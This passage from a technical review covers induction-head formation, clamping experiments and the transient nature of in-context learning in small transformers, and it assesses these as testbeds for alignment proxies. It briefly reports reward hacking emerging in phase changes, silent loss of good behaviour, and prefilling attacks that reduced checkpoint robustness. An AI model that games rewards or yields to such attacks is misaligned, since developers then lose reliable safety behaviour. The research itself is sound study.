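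Changing the training data can move the transition. In *Patterning* (2026), Wang and Murfet changed the weight of repeated patterns in the training data of a language model with 3 million parameters. Amplifying the patterns made induction develop earlier and faster, and suppressing them nearly eliminated induction.

Such an intervention probably has to start well before the window. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the examples with the greatest influence on induction heads are spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples within the window. This evidence suggests that the circuit builds up steadily and becomes visible only when it passes a threshold. Here too, a "before" checkpoint taken just ahead of the window may already contain part of the mechanism.

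### Cost and public checkpoints

Olsson and colleagues trained each of their small models for 10,000 steps, on about 10 billion tokens, and saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, for a total of 200. About 40 of these fall in the window of 1 to 3 billion tokens, enough to follow the change closely. Training a two-layer model with feed-forward networks takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. This is several thousand times as many as the grokking run of Nanda and colleagues, but takes only several hours to a day on one current GPU.

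Measurement adds to the computation required. Such a model has 24 attention heads, so removing each one at all 200 checkpoints takes 4,800 evaluations. Olsson and colleagues used 10,000 texts per evaluation. If each text has 512 tokens, the ablations need about as much computation as the training did.

The smallest models trained by Aoyama and colleagues take about a tenth as much computation, with two layers, 50 million parameters and a billion training tokens. At small batch sizes, the phase change occurs within the first tenth of such a run, so an experiment with sixty runs should take days on a single GPU.

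Experimenters can avoid training a model if a public one has early enough checkpoints. Pythia has 154 for each model size, from the random starting weights to 300 billion tokens. After the starting weights, checkpoints were saved at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step. For Pythia's settings, the equation from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that the change starts near step 390, and Yin and Steinhardt saw the heads around step 1,000. Pythia therefore has checkpoints before and after the change, but only a few during it.

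In other model suites, the first public checkpoint comes later in training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia with two model families from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo 1B's first public checkpoint comes after 2 billion tokens. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token, has its first after 20 billion tokens. OLMoE had already formed its induction circuit by then, so its public checkpoints provide no measurement from before the circuit formed.

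Aoyama and colleagues consider even the earliest OLMo checkpoints too late to show induction heads forming, but Xu dates the circuit's formation in OLMo 1B to 23 billion training tokens. Xu sampled few checkpoints and counted only heads that attended to the right token at least 50 times as strongly as to others, so weaker induction heads may have formed long before. Experimenters should measure prefix matching at the first checkpoint before relying on OLMo.

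Xu also compared the heads in the circuit at its formation with those in it at the end of training. Of all the heads in either set, only about a third were in both. Some early heads lost the function, and others gained it later. The result comes from a single-author preprint and three models, but it suggests identifying the induction heads again at each checkpoint before removing them. Public checkpoints are also limited because they contain no alignment proxy. To add one, an experimenter would have to resume training from a checkpoint before the phase change.

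### A transition before there is much to align

Olsson and colleagues argue that the phase change matters for safety. If abilities can form abruptly, so could undesired or dangerous behaviour, leaving researchers and society less time to prepare. Citing earlier work, they say that reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in ways its developers did not intend, can emerge in a phase change. Studying one phase change closely in small models might therefore yield lessons about others. They add that in-context learning makes a model's behaviour harder to anticipate, because the behaviour can change during use without further training.

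*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of how copying emerges in a simplified model. With standard attention, the loss drops discontinuously, while a linear variant improves continuously at first. According to the paper, if capabilities can arrive without warning, a model could move into a higher risk class before anyone has taken the appropriate precautions.

These arguments support studying abrupt change in general, but they do not show that this particular change suits a test of alignment. A serious drawback is that it happens early in training. Before induction heads form, a model predicts mostly from the frequencies of tokens and short sequences. In Olsson and colleagues' models, predictions at this stage largely stopped improving after about the 50th token of a text. Such a model cannot meaningfully follow instructions or decline a request. The experiment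 also cannot test Millidge's claim that models learn about human values from large amounts of text, because the model has seen only a small part of that text and can make little use of it.

The proxy has to be learnable from simple statistics. One example is a rule that a marker token is always followed by a refusal token, which the model can learn as a fixed pair. The experimenter could then present a text in which the marker has already appeared with a different successor. Before the phase change, the model should still produce the refusal. Afterwards, the induction heads favour the successor in the text, as they favoured "Dursley" over "Potter", and the model may stop following the rule. This would test a very small part of the conjecture, namely whether a new ability overrides an older habit.

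Delaying the phase change might allow a richer proxy. The modified model of Şahin and colleagues learned a good deal of language and some few-shot tasks with little copying. An experimenter could train a proxy into such a model, then restore the missing part of the loss so that induction heads form late. It is not known whether they would still form abruptly. The modified model is also a poor control for general ability, since its loss on held-out text at step 5,000 was 3.76, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model.

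## Induction heads grown in a controlled few-shot task

A language model learns grammar, facts and much else while its induction heads form, which makes it hard to find out why the heads appear so abruptly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on an artificial task that requires little more than the induction circuit. Each run takes only minutes, so they could repeat it many times and intervene in the network while it learned.

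### Two labelled characters and a query

Every input consists of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character that matches one of them. The network has to output the matching character's label. If the input shows character A with label 3, character B with label 1 and then A again, the answer is 3. The researchers drew new labels at random for every sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help. An induction head solves the task by copying the label that followed the earlier A.

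The characters came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,600 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Most of the experiments used one drawing each of 50 characters, and five labels. Setting aside a fifth of the label pairs for testing left 78,400 different training sequences. A pretrained image network with fixed weights converted each drawing into a vector. The transformer had two layers with eight attention heads each and no feed-forward networks, and it was trained only on its answer to the query.

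Random guessing among five labels would give 20% accuracy. The network reached about 50% and stayed there for a while. It had learned that the answer must be one of the two labels in the input, and it gave each about half of the probability, which produces a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Then the loss dropped abruptly to almost zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. During the drop, heads in the second layer began to attend to the correct label far more than to the wrong one.

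Singh and colleagues tested separately whether the network had learned general matching and general copying. For matching, they used 100 characters that had never appeared in training. For copying, they used pairs of labels that had never appeared together. The network generalized strongly in both tests, so it had not simply memorized the training sequences. These test inputs differ more from the training data than modular addition allows, since a network that has grokked addition cannot handle a number it never saw in training. But the format never changes, and because each character has only one drawing, the query is always an exact copy of a character in the input.

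### Redundant heads and misleading ablations

All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. Head 3 emerged first and became the strongest. Removing Head 3 from the finished network lowered accuracy to about 98%, and removing any other single head hardly changed it. Taken alone, these ablations would suggest that seven of the heads do nothing and that even Head 3 is barely needed.

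In the opposite ablation, the researchers switched off every head in the second layer except one and measured how well the remaining head did alone. Head 3 reached about 98%, and several of the weaker heads also performed well. Head 3 could therefore nearly replace the other seven heads, which together could replace it. Removing a single component can make it look useless if others can do the same job. The single-head ablations of Olsson and colleagues may understate the importance of induction heads for the same reason. To remove the new ability and see what happens to an alignment proxy, an experimenter has to remove the whole group of heads.

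The network does not need this redundancy to learn. Singh and colleagues trained it again with only one second-layer head active, and did this for each head in turn. Every head learned the task almost perfectly by itself, though the jump came later than in the full network. Extra heads seem to speed up learning, and they affect each other. For example, Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but one of the slowest to learn alone. The first layer is redundant too. Any one of its three previous-token heads was enough to lift at least one strong induction head above chance.

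### Clamping and the three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues used clamping to find out what makes the jump abrupt. Clamping holds chosen activations at fixed values throughout training. It changes what the network still has to learn, unlike ablating a checkpoint, which shows what the network uses at that point. In one case, the researchers forced a second-layer head to put all its attention on the correct label from the first step, so the network only had to learn to turn that label into an answer.

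A simple calculation shows why separate parts that each learn smoothly could produce a sudden change together. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². Gradient descent then changes *a* at the rate

(1 − *abc*) × *bc*

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate starts at about 0.01. Each number grows slowly at first because the other two are small. As they grow, they speed each other up, so the loss has a long plateau and then falls rapidly. If *b* and *c* are 1 from the start, the rate for *a* starts at 0.9, the plateau disappears, and *a* approaches its target exponentially. Singh and colleagues worked with a version of this model that has vectors instead of single numbers.

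They then clamped different parts of the induction circuit and looked for the point at which the plateau disappeared:

| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Abruptly, over about 200,000 sequences |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Everything else | Abruptly, much as before |
| The first layer's whole contribution | Matching and copying | More sharply, over about 75,000 sequences |
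| Copying | The first layer and matching | After a short plateau, over about 50,000 sequences |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Almost exponentially |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Exponentially, with no plateau |

They use these results to divide the circuit into three subcircuits: the previous-token step in the first layer, matching in the second layer, and copying the label to the output. Earlier work focused on finding the right token and mostly treated copying as easy.

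Matching and copying each grew smoothly when the network had nothing else to learn. The researchers never used clamping to make the first layer learn alone, so its smooth growth is an inference. When they clamped the first layer, they also kept its output separate from the other information at each position, which made the remaining task slightly easier than in a normal run.

The division does explain how the training data affect the timing. Adding characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump in the full network, so an experimenter can postpone the transition in either way and know which component is responsible. The experimenter could also use clamping to build a control run.

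Copying grows smoothly when the network learns nothing else, but ordinary progress measures would not have shown this. When the researchers took checkpoints from a normal run and gave each one perfect matching, the loss still fell abruptly across checkpoints. In a normal run, copying is delayed until the other subcircuits form, and measurements on saved checkpoints cannot separate that delay from the difficulty of copying itself.

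### Why the components wait for each other

Reddy (2023), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, had already proposed a mathematical account of the jump. The input in his task contains *N* labelled items and a query, and there are *L* possible labels; he mostly used *N* = 8 and *L* = 32. The network has two attention layers with one head each, and a small feed-forward classifier that produces the answer. He reduced it to three numbers. Here β is how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, α is how strongly the second layer matches the query, and ξ is how well the classifier translates a label from the context into an answer. The loss is

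ln(1 + (*N* − 1)*e*^(−*z*) + (*L* − *N*)*e*^(−*z*′))

where

*z* = ξ(*e*^*y* − 1) / (*e*^*y* + 2*N*)

*z*′ = ξ*e*^*y* / (*e*^*y* + 2*N*)

*y* = α*e*^β / (*e*^β + *N*)

The value *z* is the lead of the correct label over the other labels in the context, and *z*′ is its lead over labels not in the context.

All three numbers start at zero, where changing β does nothing because α multiplies it, and changing α does nothing because ξ multiplies the result. Only ξ can start to grow, at a rate of (*L* − *N*)/(*L*(2*N* + 1)), or about 0.04 with 8 items and 32 labels. As ξ slowly grows, the network learns to pick one of the labels in the context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8. Once ξ is large enough, α and β grow rapidly and the loss drops sharply. The 50% plateau in the task of Singh and colleagues comes from the same partial strategy, with two of the five labels in the input.

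If the context already contains every possible label, then *L* = *N*, the starting rate is zero and the partial strategy gains nothing. Reddy tested this case in the full network with eight labels and eight items. Only two of six runs with different random seeds learned to use the context properly, while the other four settled on a worse solution. The task should therefore have more labels than any single input contains, or many runs may never make the transition.

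Reddy's equations leave out the randomness of training, the limited dimension of the vectors and the interference from the items themselves. They also place the correct label at an average position in the input. He warns that the slow phase may be unnecessary in language models whose input and output layers share weights, because their output layer can recognize labels from the start.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) derived three very similar quantities from the training process itself. Their simplified transformer has two attention layers and 28*D*² weights (about 115,000 for *D* = 64), where *D* is the length of the vector for each item. They proved that training moves these weights only within a 19-dimensional subspace, so 19 numbers describe the entire network at every step, however large it is. The proof assumes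 that all weights start at zero, that every step averages over all possible data, and that the data have no preferred direction. A network they trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent ended up with the predicted structure.

Only three of the 19 numbers grew large, one for each stage of the circuit: attention to the preceding item, matching, and output. When the network could learn only these three, the loss followed almost the same curve and fell slightly earlier. The other 16 therefore do not help the induction head form in this model.

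The three numbers always emerge in the same order, starting from the output. An untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the context, and the correct label makes up only about 1/*N* of that average. This is enough for the output layer to start learning, in time proportional to *N*. The second layer can then start to learn matching, but it depends on an equally diluted signal from the first layer, which slows it by another factor of *N*, to a time proportional to *N*². The first layer follows quickly once the other two are in place. For long contexts, doubling the number of labelled items should therefore roughly quadruple the time until the induction head forms.

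This law requires stronger assumptions than the 19-dimensional result: only the three numbers can change, training proceeds continuously, all input vectors are at right angles to each other, and the query always matches the last item in the context. It also should not be applied to language models. In the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to pretraining runs, doubling the context length reduces the number of steps before induction heads emerge by about a third but increases the number of tokens by about 30%. One likely reason is that a language model learns from every token, so a longer sequence also provides more training signal, while in the simplified task a longer context only makes the single answer harder to find.

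### A transition in the amount of data

The Bayesian theory in *Phase Transitions in Attention* covers only the first step of the circuit. A single attention layer has to output the previous token at every position. The theory gives the most probable attention pattern after training on a given number of sequences. One of the two competing patterns spreads attention evenly over the whole input, and the other puts it all on the previous token.

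With standard attention, the even pattern is more probable when there are few sequences, and the copying pattern when there are many. In the main example, the two are equally probable at about 300 sequences, where the best solution jumps from one to the other. Networks trained with Adam, a common optimizer, switched at about the same point. The number of sequences required for the switch grows roughly as ℓ(ln ℓ)², where ℓ is the input length. With linear attention, a simplified form common in theoretical work, the network first learns the even pattern and then shifts gradually to copying.

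The calculation assumes a very wide network, long inputs, strong regularization and tokens drawn independently at random. It compares finished networks that learned from different amounts of data, so its conclusion that standard attention gives no advance signal of the jump does not rule out a signal in successive checkpoints of a single training run. Reddy found clear signs of the partial strategy well before his network's accuracy jumped. The calculation could still be useful for choosing controls, because two networks trained on almost the same amount of data could differ sharply in whether they copy, though nobody has shown this for the complete two-layer circuit.

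### Tasks with several stages

The character task has one plateau and one jump. Other tasks produce a series of them, so an experimenter could use those tasks to check whether a proxy that survives one transition also survives the next.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer attention-only transformers on Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. Each sequence came from a new random chain with two or three symbols, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. Suppose there are three symbols, and symbol 1 has followed five of the seven 2s so far. The best estimate of the probability that symbol 1 will follow the next 2 is (5 + 1)/(7 + 3) = 0.6. The network learns to make this estimate with what the researchers call a statistical induction head,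 which attends to the successors of all earlier 2s rather than copying a single one.

At first the network gave every symbol the same probability. It then learned to count how often each symbol had appeared, and improved very little for a long time before switching rapidly to counting pairs. One-layer networks never made this switch. When each symbol depended on the previous two, networks with three heads per layer went through four stages, from equal probabilities to counting single symbols, then pairs, then triples.

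The intermediate solution seems to slow learning in Edelman and colleagues' task. When they changed the training data so that the frequencies of single symbols carried no information, the networks learned to count pairs much faster. In Reddy's task, by contrast, removing the partial strategy made most runs fail. The difference probably depends on which components the partial strategy trains. In Reddy's task, picking a label from the context trains the output stage, which the induction circuit needs later. In Edelman and colleagues' simplified model, the early updates push the first layer to attend to the current symbol, but the final solution requires it to attend to the previous one.

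*Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on three tasks, each a fixed table that assigned a label to each of 64 kinds of item. Each input contained four labelled items from one table, followed by a query item that was usually not among the four. The network had to memorize the query's label in all three tables and use the examples to identify which table applied.

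A two-layer network with one head per layer learned this in three stages, each with its own circuit:

- It ignored the examples and answered from its weights alone, with an accuracy of 30–40%.
- It took into account which labels appeared in the examples, but not which items they belonged to, and reached about 75%.
- It combined each item with its label, identified the table and reached 100%.

The middle strategy works by elimination. In a simpler version with two tables, eight items and eight labels, the network might narrow the query's label to 2 or 5. If another item in the examples has label 5, the answer must be 2. Four examples rule out one of the two labels with probability 4/7, and otherwise the network picks one at random, so its accuracy should be 4/7 + ½ × 3/7, or about 79%. Networks restricted to this circuit came very close to the predicted accuracies. With 32 items the prediction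 falls to 56%, hardly better than the 50% expected from picking at random. This explains why networks skipped the middle stage when there were many items.

When Minegishi and colleagues used two heads per layer, the plateaus disappeared and accuracy rose smoothly. The heads' attention patterns still changed abruptly, so accuracy alone would not show when they changed. One head came to resemble the final circuit, while the other kept relying on information stored in the weights. The network's final ability is also limited, because it learns to recognize three familiar tables and doesn't have to learn a fourth from the examples.

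### Understanding and cost compared with grokking

Researchers understand the finished algorithm about equally well in both settings. The induction circuit is simpler than the trigonometric one, but the eight-head network uses several copies of it together, which the mathematical theories do not cover.

The cause of the jump is clearer for the induction circuit than for grokking. Clamping during training shows directly that the abruptness depends on components learning together, and two mathematical models lead to the same conclusion. These results are not fully independent, because Muşat and colleagues built on Reddy's work.

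The two hosts also differ in what the network can do before the jump. A network that is about to grok already answers its training examples correctly. In the character task, training and test performance jump together, and before then the network can do little more than choose between the two labels in its context. An alignment proxy for this task has to be something the network can learn at that stage. It could be a sixth label that the network must give whenever a marker appears.

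The jump is also less sudden than the word "jump" suggests. Singh and colleagues trained for about a million sequences, and the main fall in the loss took about 200,000 of them. That is a fifth of the run, a larger share than cleanup took in the main grokking run of Nanda and colleagues. The data are somewhat more like a language model's, though, because the network goes through its training set only about 13 times.

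The strongest argument for the character task is that it takes little computation and effort. The attention layers have roughly 33,000 weights, if the heads divide the 64-dimensional vectors in the usual way. The estimate used for grokking then gives about 10¹² operations per run, several hundred times fewer than for the addition run of Nanda and colleagues. Singh and colleagues needed about seven minutes per run on a 2018 laptop, so sixty runs would take seven hours. Each run would have taken five and a half hours without the compiler they used. Their code is public and already supports clamping, which saves an experimenter much of the work of building the measurements.

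## In-context learning that emerges and then fades

In the character task of Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, every sequence had newly assigned labels, so the network could succeed only through in-context learning. If each character keeps one label throughout training, the network can also memorize the labels, known as in-weights learning. The balance between the two can shift as training continues. In-context learning may emerge, peak and then disappear, which researchers call transience.

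### Data that favour in-context learning

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, asked why language models learn from examples in a prompt although nobody explicitly trains them to. They suspected that three properties of the training text were responsible. First, a rare word, such as a character's name, tends to occur several times close together, a property called burstiness. Second, a few words are very common while a great many are rare. Third, many words have more than one meaning.

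The researchers built these properties into sequences of handwritten characters from Omniglot. Each sequence showed eight characters with their labels, then a query character whose label the transformer had to give. In bursty sequences, the query's class (the kind of character it is) appeared three times among the eight examples. A second class also appeared three times, so the network could not find the answer by picking the most common label. In the other sequences, the characters were random and rarely included the query's class.

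A larger share of bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less in-weights learning. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had the same effect, and networks trained on many classes had memorized less even after an equal number of exposures to each class. Giving a class several possible labels, or more varied drawings, also favoured in-context learning. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, never learned from context on such data when matched for size.

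None of these networks kept both strategies at a high level. Chan and colleagues trained one that did by using a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank *x* appears with probability proportional to 1/*x*^α. At α = 0, all classes are equally common, and the network used only the context. At α = 1, where the second most common class appears half as often as the first, the network memorized the ten most common classes and still learned new ones from context. With more skew, it lost in-context learning. Word frequencies in natural languages have an exponent of about 1, which may help explain why language models can both memorize and learn from context.

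Chan and colleagues also noticed that some networks moved from in-context to in-weights learning as training went on. They stopped training at 500,000 steps, too early to see how far this shift would go.

### Two tests that tell the strategies apart

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network up to a hundred times longer. Their standard transformer had 12 layers, eight attention heads per layer and vectors of length 64. An image network trained jointly with it converted the drawings into vectors. The data had 1,600 classes with 20 drawings each. Most runs lasted 50 million steps, with 32 sequences per step and two random seeds per condition. Every training sequence was bursty, so the context always contained the answer.

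Suppose character X always has label 23 in training, Y has 24, A has 0 and B has 1. A training sequence might contain three Xs, three Ys, one A and one B, each followed by its label, and then X as the query. The network can copy 23 from the context or recall it from its weights. Both strategies give the right answer, so training accuracy doesn't reveal which one the network uses.

The in-context evaluator contains four Xs and four Ys with changed labels, for example 0 for X and 1 for Y, followed by an X for the network to label. Copying the label from the context gives the correct answer, 0. The researchers compare only the network's scores for 0 and 1, so a network that ignores the context gets about 50% right by chance.

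The in-weights evaluator gives the network eight other characters with their usual labels, followed by X as the query. Neither X nor 23 appears in the context, so the network can answer 23 only if it has memorized X's label or guesses correctly, which has a 1 in 1,600 chance.

The in-weights evaluator probably understates memorization, because in training the right label was always in the context. When Singh and colleagues put the right label in the context but next to the wrong character, accuracy was higher and rose sooner. This suggests the network partly used what it had memorized to choose among the labels it was shown.

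They also tried a stricter in-context test that swaps the labels, so that X has 24 and Y has 23. The network must override a memorized label that also appears in the context. With 1,600 classes, the networks never did so in more than half of the cases. With 12,800 classes, they passed that mark for a while, then increasingly returned to the memorized label. The decline appeared sooner than on the standard test, which makes the swapped labels a useful early warning. These checks used a fixed image network and shorter runs.

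### The rise and the decay

In the standard setting, in-context accuracy rose, peaked some time after step 500,000 and then slowly declined. Accuracy on the in-weights evaluator rose slowly. Meanwhile the network answered all its training sequences correctly and the training loss kept falling, so neither training accuracy nor training loss showed that the network was losing an ability.

In the earlier cases that Chan and colleagues saw, in-context learning faded because some training sequences were not bursty, and the network could solve those only by memorizing. Singh and colleagues removed this pressure to memorize, but in-context learning still faded.

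They suggest that in-context learning fades because attention never puts exactly all its weight on the matching example. An answer copied from context then stays slightly less certain than a memorized one, and even small gains in certainty lower the loss. They did not test this explanation.

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) proposes more generally that in-context learning should fade when it is less accurate than in-weights learning. Suppose there are two possible labels, and each label in the data is independently wrong with probability *p*. A network that recalls the usual label errs with probability *p*. A network that copies the label from a single example errs when either that label or the query's own label is wrong, but not both, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 0.1, the error rates are 10% and 18%, so memorization should replace copying.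 Additional relevant examples in the context would narrow the gap.

In some of that paper's experiments, in-context learning had not completely disappeared after millions of steps, and other experiments suggested that it might never fade. Singh and colleagues trained for longer, so the results conflict less than they seem to, but fading is not inevitable.

The fading also occurs in tasks that don't use labelled characters. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) reproduced it on another artificial task, where the model first learned a solution that worked on new data, then replaced it with one that fitted the training data better but took longer to learn. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the fading even in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads.

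### What changes the timing

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data, with these effects on in-context accuracy:

| Change | Peak | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect; lower with 18 layers than with 12 | About the same |
| Longer vectors (a wider network) | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per class, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Faster |
| More classes, from 1,600 to 12,800 | Higher | Slower |
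| Zipfian skew with α = 1 | Much later | Slower |
| Zipfian skew with α = 2 | In-context learning never emerges | None |
| Language-model token embeddings instead of drawings | Lower and earlier | Faster |

The number of classes matters more than the amount of data. With 256,000 drawings in total, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings than with 1,600 classes of 160.

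Width might have this effect because a wider network is better at in-context learning, or because it has more room for both strategies. To test these explanations, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that allowed only one strategy. Width consistently helped in-weights learning but not in-context learning, which supports the idea that the two compete for space in a narrow network. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) looks for the cause inside a smaller network.

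The researchers took token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, and grouped similar ones into 3,200 classes of five. Across eight such data sets, in-context learning faded wherever it emerged, though with one set of starting weights it did not emerge. The task was still to label a query, so these results show only that fading does not depend on images.

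### Regularization and the contrast with grokking

L2 regularization adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a small coefficient, to the loss, so it favours small weights, as weight decay does. As Singh and colleagues raised the coefficient, in-context accuracy declined more slowly, until it no longer declined within the run and in-weights accuracy rose and fell instead. With coefficients above 0.0001, in-context learning became transient again, and the networks never learned to answer from their weights.

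They also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers. Applying it to the feed-forward layers or the image network reduced the fading. Earlier research had located memorized facts mainly in feed-forward layers, so weight decay probably reduces the fading by making memorization harder.

Singh and colleagues call the transience of in-context learning "in a sense" the opposite of grokking, because memorized answers replace a general method. Small weights seem to favour the general solution in both cases, and Varma and colleagues base their explanation of grokking on the same idea.

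Like ungrokking, the fading of in-context learning ends in memorization, but it happens without a change in the training data, and weight decay can prevent it. The fading is also harder to detect, because the network still labels familiar characters correctly in new sequences and fails only when the context assigns a label it has not memorized.

### A gain and a loss in one run

In-context learning emerges much faster than it fades. Chan and colleagues found strong in-context learning within 500,000 steps, or 1% of a 50-million-step run. Singh and colleagues describe the loss as gradual and warn that developers may not notice it. Therefore, only the rise resembles the sudden gain in the sharp left turn. Experimenters need frequent checkpoints early in the run but can space them widely during the decline.

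The later loss of in-context learning still allows a second measurement on the same network. Suppose the alignment proxy is again a special label triggered by a marker, and that it stops working on some inputs as in-context learning emerges. If it recovers as in-context learning fades, the new ability probably caused the failure. If it doesn't recover, either the new ability caused a lasting change or something else caused the failure.

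Recovery alone would not prove that the fading caused it, since millions more training steps could also have restored the proxy. A run with L2 regularization can serve as a control, because in-context learning persists there. If the proxy recovers in that run too, the fading did not cause the recovery. The regularization may affect the proxy directly, however, so the experimenter should first check that the two runs behave alike before the fading begins.

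The decline also allows a test of silent failure. Suppose the network has learned to follow a rule given in the context, and in training the rule always gives answers that the network could instead memorize. As in-context learning fades, the network would stop following new rules while its training loss continued to improve. Good behaviour could therefore become shallow without anyone noticing. This differs from the sharp left turn because no capability jumps.

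The main drawback is the length of training. Fifty million steps amount to 1.6 billion sequences of 17 items. If the feed-forward layers have the usual size, the transformer has about 590,000 weights, and training it takes roughly 10¹⁷ operations, about 160 times as many as Nanda and colleagues' addition run. The image network also has to process 14 billion drawings, which probably takes even more computation. Singh and colleagues used 16 Google TPU cores. Converting the drawings to fixed vectors beforehand would remove most of the image processing, and in-context learning faded sooner in the experiments that did this.

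The long training also makes the set-up less realistic. There are so many possible sequences that the network almost never sees one twice, but it sees each of the 32,000 drawings about 450,000 times. A language model sees most names and facts far less often, so it has less chance to memorize them.

### Does it happen in language models?

Singh and colleagues did not run experiments on language models, but they suggested that the large vocabulary and Zipfian skew of text might delay fading in those models. They also warned that fading could appear as developers train small models for longer. Later findings depend on which kind of in-context learning researchers measure.

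In-context learning fades most clearly for words that a model has never seen. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori et al., 2024) studied checkpoints of BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, using sentences such as "The dog is happy" with the noun and adjective replaced by random vectors. Position alone still shows which is the noun. Early in training, a simple classifier could tell the two apart from the model's internal vectors, but by the end it did no better than chance. The same pattern appeared in Pythia-1.4B.

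For real words, the change was slower and less harmful. When the researchers swapped words to give "The happy is dog", the model's internal vectors increasingly reflected each word's usual part of speech rather than its position. This shift toward in-weights learning does no harm in ordinary sentences. In a related artificial task, resetting all the word vectors every 1,000 steps preserved the ability to handle random vectors, because the network could no longer rely on information stored in the word vectors. L2 regularization did not preserve this ability. Experimenters should therefore check which form of in-context learning a control run preserves.

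The ability to copy familiar tokens does not decline in this way. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested the final checkpoints of Pythia on sequences of random tokens that partly repeated. Models with more than 400 million parameters continued them correctly in 93 to 100% of cases. The models copied rare tokens less reliably than common ones, but that gap stabilized during training. Pythia-1.4B thus lost the ability to handle random vectors but still copied real tokens almost perfectly.

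Newer models trained on far more text show the same pattern. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examined OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. At every checkpoint, up to about 4 trillion tokens, the models' most likely answer was a label that the prompt had repeated. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found a late improvement on a harder in-context task. The 7-billion-parameter model ranked the correct form first on 53% of prompts at the end of its main training stage, and on 69% in the released version. The final stage used different data, so the improvement may not be due to longer training.

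Unlike the in-context evaluator, these tests rarely set the context against a memorized answer. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, did so by flipping labels in the examples, for instance marking positive film reviews as negative. They followed the open model families OLMo 3 and Apertus through training. Larger models often used the flipped labels, but this ability appeared and disappeared repeatedly instead of fading once. Accuracy with correct labels stayed stable.

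Their most dramatic case is a different kind of failure. The prompt contained subtraction and addition problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a problem whose answer broke the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 got this last problem right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. At the low point, the model was still using the context, but it continued the number pattern instead of doing the arithmetic.

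Wen and colleagues attribute the swings to competition between mechanisms for limited capacity, and to the influence of recent training data on which mechanism prevails. When they continued training one checkpoint on data chosen to favour either the pattern or the arithmetic, the behaviour settled in the intended direction. It kept swinging when the data was chosen at random. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2024) also found fluctuations in eight language models, along with competition between recognizing a familiar task and learning a new one from the examples.

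There is therefore little evidence that in-context learning fades steadily in language models as it did in the character experiments, apart from the result on unseen words. One likely reason is that ordinary text contains much that no model can memorize in advance, such as who is speaking in a new story. In the character experiments, every character had a fixed label, so a model could memorize the labels and no longer need the context.

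The swings also affected alignment. Wen and colleagues gave two OLMo 3 checkpoints the same further training, which included 1,000 safety examples, and tested them with prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 53% for robustness, and the one from 4.9 trillion scored 21%. They chose these two because they differed sharply on the simpler tests, so the gap is not typical. Even so, researchers who compare one checkpoint before a transition with one after it could mistake such a swing for an effect of the transition. Measuring several neighbouring checkpoints on each side would help them tell the two apart.

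## Why in-context learning fades in a two-layer model

Singh, Chan and colleagues saw in-context learning fade in 12-layer networks, whose depth makes their internals hard to trace. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, by Aaditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz and others, reproduces the fading in a two-layer network and explains much of it.

The network has eight attention heads per layer, vectors of length 64 and no feed-forward layers. The researchers flipped and rotated Omniglot characters to get 12,800 training classes, each with 20 drawings and one permanent label. Every training sequence showed two labelled characters and then a query from the same class as one of them, usually a different drawing, so either strategy could succeed.

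In the two-layer model, in-context learning rose and faded within about 20 million sequences, while a standard run of the 12-layer network uses 1.6 billion. By the estimate used for grokking, training on 20 million sequences takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, a fraction of what Nanda and colleagues' addition run needs. Most of these operations are in the output layer, which scores all 12,800 labels.

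### Two tests on one character

The main tests here were two unusual kinds of sequence that the earlier experiments had used as side checks. Suppose character X always has label 23 in training and character Y always has label 24.

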